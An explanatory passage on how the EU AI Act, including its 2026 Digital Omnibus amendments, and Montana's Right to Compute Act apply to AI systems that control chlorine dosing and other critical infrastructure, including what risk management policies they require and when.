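At a European water works, an AI system that watches for chlorine overdoses and stops the pump would have a safety function. The AI system that chooses the chlorine dose might not, if its provider sells it only to automate dosing and save chemicals, even though a mistake by that system could cause the overdose. Since so much would depend on the provider's description, an operator shouldn't assume that a system sold for "optimisation" is harmless.

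The dosing system may still qualify by another route. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains a definition that also appears to cover components whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. A model that can poison a town by malfunctioning seems to fit this definition. The preamble suggests otherwise for systems meant solely to automate, so providers and regulators may disagree about such models until the Commission or a court settles the question.

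In the US state of Montana, the Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's ownership and use of computing resources. It also requires any organisation that deploys a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI risk. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

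The Montana duty arises after the organisation deploys the system, so the law doesn't require a water utility to finish its policy before the AI starts controlling valves. The law also leaves the policy's contents largely to the operator, who could include the five stages and a manual fallback or address the same risks with just passwords and a support contract.
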